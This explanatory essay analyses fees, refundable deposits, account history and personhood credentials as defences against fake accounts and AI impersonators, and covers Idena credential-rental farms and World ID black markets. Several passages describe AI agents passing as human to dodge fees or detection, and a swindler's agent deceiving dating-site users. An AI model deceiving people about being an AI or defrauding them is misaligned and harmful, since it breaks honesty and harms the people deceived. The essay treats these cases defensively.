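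It is unknown whether this happened. In July 2026, X's page still promised to share results "soon" and gave no figures for bots or sign-ups. That month, X spent 24 hours posting live updates on its fight against chatbot spam, according to *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026). The continuing spam doesn't show that the fee failed, because the test covered only two countries. The fee also applied only to new accounts on the web version, not the mobile app, as The Conversation noted, so the test was a weak trial of the idea.

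*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) cites an experiment by Kraut and colleagues in which charging postage for email made senders more selective and reduced the number of messages. Charges that varied with use had a stronger effect than a flat charge for access. X's annual fee is flat, since an account can post a thousand times for the same dollar. Recipients in the experiment also didn't treat postage as a sign that a message was worth reading, so a fee may not restore trust among users.

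Belfiore (2026) reports in *Twitter.now* that Operation Bluebird, a startup using the old Twitter name, opened early access to its own network in August 2026 for at least $20. At that price, the 80 fake accounts that emptied the invented 400-person forum would cost $1,600 in fees, on top of $24 a month to run. The startup has not published any measurements of the fee's effect on bots. Its early members may not be typical, because Operation Bluebird's *The Square Is Back* presents joining partly as a way to support a small team against X's owner.

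The administrator of toot.wales, a server on the social network Mastodon, charges AI agents $100 per account and $10 per email. In September 2026, jaz (2026) published a message from an agent named Arkady, which had signed up before reading the policy. Arkady wrote that it could not meet the terms and asked for its account to be deleted. jaz planned to remind it that it still owed $110. The fees apply only to agents that identify themselves as AI, so an agent can avoid them by pretending to be human.

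### A bond on each message

A deposit can cost an impersonator more than an honest user, even though both put down the same amount. Loder and colleagues applied this idea to email with an "attention bond". A recipient sets the amount that strangers must put down to reach them. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the money or keeps it. People who already know each other can skip the bond.

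If the recipient sets a bond of φ and keeps it with probability p, the sender's expected cost is p × φ. Suppose the bond is 50 cents, and a recipient keeps it for 90% of advertisements but only 2% of messages from long-lost friends. An advertiser then pays 45 cents per message on average and a friend pays 1 cent. A flat postage charge that discouraged the advertiser equally would also cost the friend 45 cents.

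The bond relies on the sender knowing what is in the message before the recipient does. Loder and colleagues show that a bond sometimes works better than a perfect spam filter, because senders can compensate recipients for reading messages that the filter would have blocked.

The recipient judges the message and also gets the money, which is the system's weak point. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that a greedy recipient may set the price too high, or collect more often from senders who can afford it than from those who waste the recipient's time. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* objected that the system would be expensive to build and a constant source of fraud. For example, a fraudster could invite strangers to write and then keep their bonds.

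### How large a deposit?

A website could require a deposit D for each account and return it after a year unless the site catches the account impersonating someone. Let q be the chance that the site catches an impersonator and e the chance that it wrongly penalises an honest user. G is again what the impersonator gains from the account, after other costs, and H is what the account is worth to an honest user.

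The impersonator expects to make G − qD, so the deposit deters abuse when qD > G. The honest user expects to gain H − eD, so the deposit is tolerable when eD < H. Together these give

G/q < D < H/e.

A suitable deposit exists only if q/e is greater than G/H. The more impersonators gain relative to honest users, the better the site must be at telling the two apart. A fee is a deposit that everyone loses, so q and e are both 1.

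Suppose an account is worth $6 to an impersonator and $5 to an honest user. No fee can work, because any fee high enough to stop the impersonator also drives away the honest user. But suppose the site instead takes a refundable deposit and keeps it if it flags the user as an impersonator. If it catches 60% of impersonators and wrongly flags 1% of honest users, any deposit between $10 and $500 will deter the impersonator but not the honest user. With a $20 deposit, the impersonator expects to lose $12 to gain $6, while the honest user expects to lose 20 cents to gain $5.

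The table shows how this range shrinks as impersonators become harder to detect. The two middle rows use detection rates that Wang, Mamaev and Leckie measured for AI agents imitating real survey respondents, and the other two rows use invented rates.

| Detection method | Caught (q) | Wrongly penalised (e) | Smallest deposit that deters | Largest tolerable deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detector | 60% | 1% | $10 | $500 |
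| Wang, Mamaev and Leckie's method | 27.7% | 5% | $22 | $100 |
| Best earlier detectors | 12% | 5% | $50 | $100 |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | $60 | $50 |

Better impersonation lowers q directly. It also tends to raise e, because a site that misses more impersonators will be tempted to act on weaker evidence, which implicates more real people. Once the site is only guessing, honest users are as likely to lose their deposits as impersonators are.

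If the deposit could have earned 5% elsewhere during the year, both sides also lose that return, and the range for the best earlier detectors becomes about $35 to $50. Many people would also refuse a one-in-twenty chance of losing $50 over an account worth $5 to them, even if the average loss were acceptable. A site that keeps forfeited deposits earns money from false accusations, so someone else should probably hear appeals or receive the deposits.

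### Account history and resale

An old account or a record of purchases can work like a fee the user has already paid. Honest users build up a history without trying, whereas an impersonator has to produce one on purpose. CircleID describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to combine email puzzles with a reputation system. A good sending record was informative because a computer that began sending email for the first time had a more than 95% chance of sending spam. Here too, honest newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have built a record.

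An account's age alone is a weak signal, because an operator can open accounts in bulk and leave them idle. At the prices assumed earlier for Facebook, it also costs only about $2.60 to open an account and have an AI model write five posts a day for a year.

Past spending is a more convincing signal. Someone who has bought $500 worth of household goods over several years wanted the goods, so the signal cost them nothing extra. An impersonator who has no use for the goods and can resell them for 60% of the price loses $200 to build the same record. Spence's condition requires this difference in cost. As with verified reviews, the signal is weaker where a seller can buy from itself.

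Resale undermines both signals because an account's history is evidence about the person who built it, not the buyer, and because an impersonator can recover the purchase price by selling the account again. If an operator pays R for an established account, misuses it, and resells it for R unless the site catches it first, the expected cost is qR, where q is the probability that the site catches it. This is the same as for a deposit of R. In the 2024 study of account sales, the median asking price for an Instagram account with a history was $298. If the site catches 27.7% of misused accounts, using one costs about $83 on average.

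A site can reduce this problem by treating an account as new when its device, country and habits all change at once. That would also affect honest people who move abroad and buy a new phone.

### Who can't pay, and who gets others to pay

Each of these requirements keeps out some honest people, and someone with enough money or stolen property can get past all of them. The table uses the figures above for a thousand accounts or, for computation, a thousand solutions.

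| Charge | Honest people it excludes | Cost of a thousand to an attacker | What a thief can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anubis's usual puzzle | People whose browsers can't run it | 31 seconds of computing | Infected computers |
| $1 fee | People without a payment card | $1,000 | Stolen cards |
| $20 deposit, 27.7% caught | People without $20 to spare | $20,000 up front, $5,540 lost | Stolen cards |
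| A year of activity | Newcomers | $2,600 and a year's wait | Hijacked accounts |

A fee that seems trivial in a rich country may not be trivial elsewhere. Pay for solving reCAPTCHAs in 2021 implied a wage of 18 cents an hour, at which a worker needs five and a half hours to earn $1 and 111 hours to earn $20. A deposit is easier to bear than a fee only for people who can do without the money. Someone who has to borrow at 30% interest could bear a deposit of at most $14 with the best earlier detectors, below the $35 needed to deter the impersonator. A site could charge less in poorer countries if it can stop operators elsewhere from claiming the discount.

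A well-funded attacker can treat the charge as an ordinary expense, as companies do with postage on junk mail. By the earlier estimate, swinging a national poll might take 630 to 3,250 accounts on an opt-in panel. With a $20 deposit on each and a 27.7% chance of being caught, the attacker would need $12,600 to $65,000 and expect to lose $3,500 to $18,000. That would discourage a bored student but probably not a foreign government. Raising the deposit to $200 would make the attack much more expensive, but the panel would lose most of its honest members.

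Attackers who use stolen computers or cards don't bear the charge themselves, whatever its size. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million infected computers, but the 3ve advertising fraud later used 1.7 million. When a card is stolen, the cardholder pays the fee at first, and the website usually has to return the money once the cardholder complains. Thieves also make small purchases to check whether stolen cards still work, so a $1 fee could attract some of them. Refunding deposits only to the card that paid stops a thief from turning them into cash, but the thief can still use the account in the meantime.

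Requiring a payment card may help more than the one-dollar fee itself, if the site limits how many accounts each card can open. An operator of fake accounts would then need a new card for every few accounts, as with phone numbers. But requiring a card also shuts out people who don't have one, even if they are willing to pay.

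## Can proof of being a unique person replace the tests?

Requiring a payment card limits fake accounts because a bank has already checked who holds the card. The website's operator can't see visitors, so it relies on the bank's check.

Douceur proved in 2002 that without a trusted authority of this kind, one party can appear as many in a large system. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a forum admits anyone whom three members vouch for, an operator who gets three accounts in can use them to admit any number of others.

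Douceur also pointed out that some systems implicitly depend on an authority. For example, a system that recognizes machines by keys built into their hardware relies on the manufacturer. But Douceur's proof concerns machines that interact only by exchanging messages. People can also meet in person, and most proposals for proving personhood rely on this at some point.

### How a personhood credential works

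A personhood credential lets its holder prove anonymously that they are one real person. The design in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) relies on two things that AI can't do: turn up in person and break modern cryptography.

Suppose a customer wants to review a kettle. She first enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, by showing a passport or other evidence she had to get in person. The issuer checks that it hasn't given her a credential before, then puts one on her phone.

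When she registers at the shop, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which convinces the shop that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone also sends a pseudonym. One way to produce it is

pseudonym = f(secret on the phone, name of the website),

where f always gives the same output for the same inputs but doesn't reveal the secret. She therefore has one pseudonym at the shop and a different one at every other site. If she tries to open a second account, the shop recognizes the pseudonym and can refuse. If it bans her, she can't come back under a new name. The shop and a forum can't tell that they have the same customer, even if they compare records with the issuer.

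The credential also expires, or the issuer periodically repeats part of the check, so a stolen or sold credential eventually stops working.

The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that none has too much power. If a site accepts four issuers and allows three accounts per credential, one person can open 12 accounts, and an operator who wants a thousand needs 84 people. A credential hides the holder's name, so it doesn't prevent someone from posing as a particular person. It also doesn't show who uses the account after registration.

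### Irises, passports, phones and friends

The four main ways of checking visitors establish different things.

| Method | What somebody checks | Proves a person? | Proves a unique person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World ID | Irises | Yes, at enrolment | Yes, unless someone fools the scanner |
| Government digital identity | Official records | Yes, at enrolment | Only if each person gets one pseudonym per site |
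| Private Access Tokens | A phone or computer | No | No, only a genuine device |
| Vouching | Acquaintance, or a video | Usually | Only if those who vouch are honest and careful |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded World, formerly called Worldcoin. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises before issuing a World ID. The project announced six million sign-ups in July 2024, which made it the largest system of its kind. Its app is now available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

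Torpey (2026) reported in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that World ID became available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026. The software compares the Orb's photograph with a new selfie and with the video call, then puts a "Human" badge on the caller's picture. A check lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend it to 30 days. World offers to install Orbs in employers' offices.

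World's list of early partners is weak evidence of demand because it includes Pantera Capital, which had bought World's cryptocurrency, and Bain Capital, whose crypto arm had also bought some. World launched tools for banks but named no bank as a customer.

Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects data and obtains consent. In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete its data after finding that it had used tokens to induce people to consent. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy regulator ordered a halt for a similar reason. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against the project. Regulators have since lifted some of the restrictions.

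Government digital identity systems build on records that most countries already keep. British Columbia already issues a credential much like the one Adler and colleagues describe. Estonia's identity card, by contrast, is meant to show which citizen signed a contract. A 2024 European Union regulation requires member states to offer, by the end of 2026, a digital identity wallet that lets people prove facts such as their age. Wallet users may choose their own pseudonyms, but a site can't count people if one person can choose several. To work as a personhood credential, a wallet would have to give each person a single pseudonym per site.

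Private Access Tokens, which Apple introduced in 2022, replace some puzzles with a check of the device. Apple confirms that a request comes from a genuine device, another company issues a token, and the website accepts the token without learning which device it was. This saves honest visitors time. But a person with 20 phones has 20 genuine devices, and a program that controls a phone can use that phone's tokens. Apple is the implicit authority, as the manufacturer was in Douceur's example.

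Other projects ask people to vouch for each other. BrightID examines a network of personal connections, while Proof of Humanity combines video submissions with a process for settling disputes (Porobov, *The Price of Forgery*, 2026). Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues) summarizes the difficulty with such systems as "Who verifies the verifier?" Vouching can work among people who have met, but it becomes less reliable as the network grows beyond them.

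### What does it cost to rent a person?

Someone who never writes reviews has little use for a credential that lets them post one, but a seller of fake reviews would pay for it. Competition should push the price down towards what the poorest holders will accept, as it did with the price of solving CAPTCHAs. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and then hand them to AI, wherever a person can open unlimited accounts with one credential.

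The best evidence comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency network whose members earned money by proving they were unique. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the network from its launch in August 2019 until May 2022. Every one to three weeks, all members had the same two minutes to solve six picture puzzles, so even an unusually quick person could keep only two or three accounts going. This is close to the simultaneous checking that Douceur's proof requires, and it stopped programs from creating fake accounts during those years.

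Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked a fifth of each member's earnings in the account, and withdrawing the money cancelled the account's verified status. A buyer couldn't trust the seller not to withdraw the money right after the sale.

Operators paid people to pass the checks instead, and kept control of the accounts. The median reward was $14 for about 15 minutes' work. At median local wages, that time was worth about 18 cents in Indonesia and 55 cents in Russia, the two countries where the researchers confirmed the practice. An operator paying those wages would have kept more than $13. In December 2020, one operator admitted to finding over 500 people willing to take part.

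By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and the distribution of almost half the rewards. Three of them controlled 19% of accounts. Idena had let many accounts share one computer to expose the hidden groups, but this also made large groups cheaper to run. Groups of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61% in under a year.

The researchers inferred the 40% from payment records. Accounts in the same group often made transfers simultaneously and sent their earnings to the same place, but the researchers couldn't see what the operators paid people or told them. Some people may have knowingly hired an operator to save themselves trouble. Still, Nikulin founded Idena and both he and Berman held its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its problems. Idena had fewer than 16,000 accounts at its peak. Its cash rewards made each account immediately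 valuable to an operator, so a forum that doesn't pay its members would attract fewer operators.

Prices for World's credentials are much less certain. In 2023 Gizmodo relayed a report by the Chinese outlet BlockBeats that iris scans were being sold on a black market. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* gives a price of less than $30 for scans from Cambodia, but it was unclear whether the scans were genuine or had worked. The company behind World denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* describes allegations that speculators persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to enrol and then sell their World IDs.

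In April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged that there was a black market in verified accounts (Basu, 2026, *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*). According to Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Are Spiking as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million Users*, ZachXBT put the price at 50 cents. No stronger source confirms that price, and the accounts may have passed an easier check than the Orb, since the app handles three kinds of proof.

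World offered people in São Paulo about $105 in tokens to enrol, and at least 400,000 did so between November 2024 and February 2025, according to company figures in Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025). Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap full identity packs undermine biometric security* reports that an identity document and matching selfie cost about as much as a takeaway meal. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a starting price of $200 for a complete synthetic identity.

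| Date | Offer | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | One Idena check | 18–55 cents | Calculation from local wages |
| 2023 | Iris scan from Cambodia | Under $30 | Press report, scans possibly not genuine |
| 2024–2025 | Enrolling with World in São Paulo | About $105 | Payment by the project, not a resale |
| January 2026 | Identity document and selfie | A takeaway meal | Trade press |
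| April 2026 | Verified World account | 50 cents | Unconfirmed report |
| September 2026 | Complete synthetic identity | From $200 | Trade press |

If the 50-cent figure is right, the price may be that low because people who had collected their tokens had no further use for the account. Even so, 50 cents would be five times the average price of a phone code for X. Paying people to enrol generally attracts those who care least about keeping the credential.

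### Why one per person still matters

Even if some people rent out their credentials for little, an operator that wants more credentials has to offer a higher rent. Suppose a forum admits only the 100,000 credential holders of one region, and 1% of them would rent out their credential for $1 a month, 5% for $5, and 15% for $20. If the operator has to pay everyone the same, 1,000 accounts cost $1,000 a month, 5,000 cost $25,000, and 15,000 cost $300,000. Opening 15,000 accounts with phone codes at 10 cents each would cost $1,500. A second operator that wants accounts on the same forum also has to find different people.

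The limit helps much less against small attacks. At $1 each, renting 45 people to review a kettle costs $45, and sellers on Amazon already recruit real customers to write reviews. A site open to the whole world is also harder to protect, because if even one in a thousand of three billion holders is willing to take part, an attacker can rent three million accounts.

Renting a credential also gets cheaper per account if it can open accounts at many sites. A credential that rents for $5 costs only 5 cents per account when an operator uses it at 100 sites, much as one phone number can serve hundreds of sites. The sites can't detect this, because each one sees a different pseudonym for the same person.

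A site can raise the rent by checking more often and banning more offenders. The least that a rented account costs per month is roughly

c × w + d × (A + L),

where c is the number of repeat checks per month, w is what the holder charges for each check, d is the monthly chance of a ban, A is the cost of finding a replacement, and L is what the holder loses by being banned. The table assumes that w is 50 cents and A is $5.

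| Invented case | Checks per month | Chance of a ban | Holder's loss | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly check, few bans | 1/12 | 5% | $0 | $0.29 |
| Monthly check, many bans | 1 | 50% | $0 | $3.00 |
| Weekly check, many bans | 4 | 50% | $0 | $4.50 |
| Monthly check, and the holder values the site | 1 | 50% | $100 | $53.00 |

The holder's own loss has by far the largest effect, but the people most willing to rent out a credential for a site are those who don't use that site. They would lose more from a ban that applied everywhere. However, such a ban would require sites to recognize the same person across sites, which the pseudonyms exist to prevent, and one mistaken ban would lock an honest person out of every site.

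Frequent checks also take up honest users' time. A 15-minute check every month adds up to three hours a year, worth $45 at $15 an hour, whereas the renter pays the holder $6. Idena's checks were even more frequent, and they didn't stop the rentals. Matching the holder's face at each use would make renting harder because the holder would have to be present, but the site would see the holder's face.

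Porobov, who works on an identity project called Upala, proposes measuring the price of a fake identity instead of guessing it. The holder of any verified account could claim a cash reward by permanently giving up the account's identity. The organizer would raise the reward until accounts started being cashed in together, which would show what a fake identity costs to get, whether the operator forged it or rented it.

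Whether an attack is profitable depends on how much money is available. If each identity costs $3 and the operator needs another $400 to get started, a $1,000 fund that pays $5 per identity would just cover the operator's costs for 200 identities. With a $10,000 fund, the same operator breaks even at a payment of about $3.13 per identity. A system that looks safe in a small trial can therefore become worth attacking once more valuable services depend on it.

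### Privacy, exclusion, coercion and power

People can replace a stolen password but not their irises. Defenders of personhood credentials reply that a website never sees the iris scan or the holder's name, and that issuers can keep very little data. World, for example, keeps a signed copy of the Orb's image on the user's phone. This protects people from websites better than showing a passport would. But users still have to trust the issuer to delete data as promised, and websites can track visitors' browsers in other ways. A dishonest site could also ask for a passport photo by pretending that the credential needs renewing.

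Credentials could shut out people who can't get one. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees often have trouble keeping theirs. Adler and colleagues reply that several kinds of issuer could serve different people, and that sites could leave basic services open to everyone. Some people who lack a digital identity might gain access to services they can't use now. But that depends on credentials staying optional. Once most users have one, readers may treat anyone without it as a probable bot, and sites have little reason to keep a good alternative.

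Some people may not freely choose to enrol or to hand over control of their credentials. One Idena operator in Egypt sent a picture of children taking part, though it is unclear whether he paid them or they thought it was a game. An employee whose boss installs an Orb at the office may find it hard to refuse. Banning payments for enrolment would remove one form of pressure, and letting people cancel and replace a credential would help those who have lost control of theirs. However, if replacement is too easy, a person can sell one credential and ask for another.

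An issuer also has power over everyone who depends on it. A government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest company could invent people and issue credentials to them. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) objects to a for-profit company running such a system. Altman's other company, OpenAI, makes the kind of AI that increases demand for proof of being human. The usual replies are published code, independent audits and competing issuers. Published code doesn't show whom an issuer has enrolled, so audits matter more. Competing issuers give people a choice, but each extra issuer a site accepts lets one person open more accounts.

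All these designs retain some form of authority. Even *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to give the subject a rigorous mathematical basis, starts from credentials that trusted authorities issue.

### Who answers for an AI agent?

When an AI agent buys body lotion for its owner, the shop needs to know who is responsible if the agent misbehaves, but it has no reason to ask whether the agent is human.

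Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signing automated requests, lets a shop check which company runs an agent. The company publishes a digital key and signs each of the agent's requests with a matching secret key, so another program can't pose as the company just by using its name. The signature doesn't identify the customer who sent the agent. The scheme also doesn't limit the number of identities, because a dishonest operator can set up new companies with new keys. Shops therefore need a list of companies they trust, which is likely to favour large ones.

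An agent could also act under its owner's personhood credential. The site would then know that a real person owns the agent, and could tell when several agents belong to the same person. For example, a seller at an online auction might get low offers from five agents. If one buyer controlled all five to make the item look worthless, the seller would see a single pseudonym. If an agent broke the rules, the site could stop its owner from sending others.

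*World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) lists agent verification among World's new banking tools. Adler and colleagues expect honest owners to verify their agents voluntarily, which would make unverified agents look suspicious. But if a site treats agents worse than people, owners have a reason to pass their agents off as people.

A personhood credential doesn't reveal its holder's name, so a victim can't use it to find out whom to sue. Being able to ban someone may be enough for a site for second-hand bicycles, but a bank usually needs a name. Requiring names everywhere would give up the privacy that personhood credentials are meant to protect.

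Proof of being a unique person doesn't stop someone from authorizing a deceptive agent. Suppose a swindler uses a genuine credential to open one account on a dating site and has an agent look for victims. The swindler is a real person with only one account, and so passes every check. Adler and colleagues argue that a swindler with one profile will do less harm than one with many. That is probably true, but an agent can hold 500 conversations at once through a single profile, which no person could do.

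A site could limit each credential to 20 new contacts a day, so a swindler with one credential would need 25 days to reach 500 people. The site would still have to recognize the fraud from the account's behaviour or wait for a victim to report it. If the swindler had rented the credential, the ban would apply to its owner.
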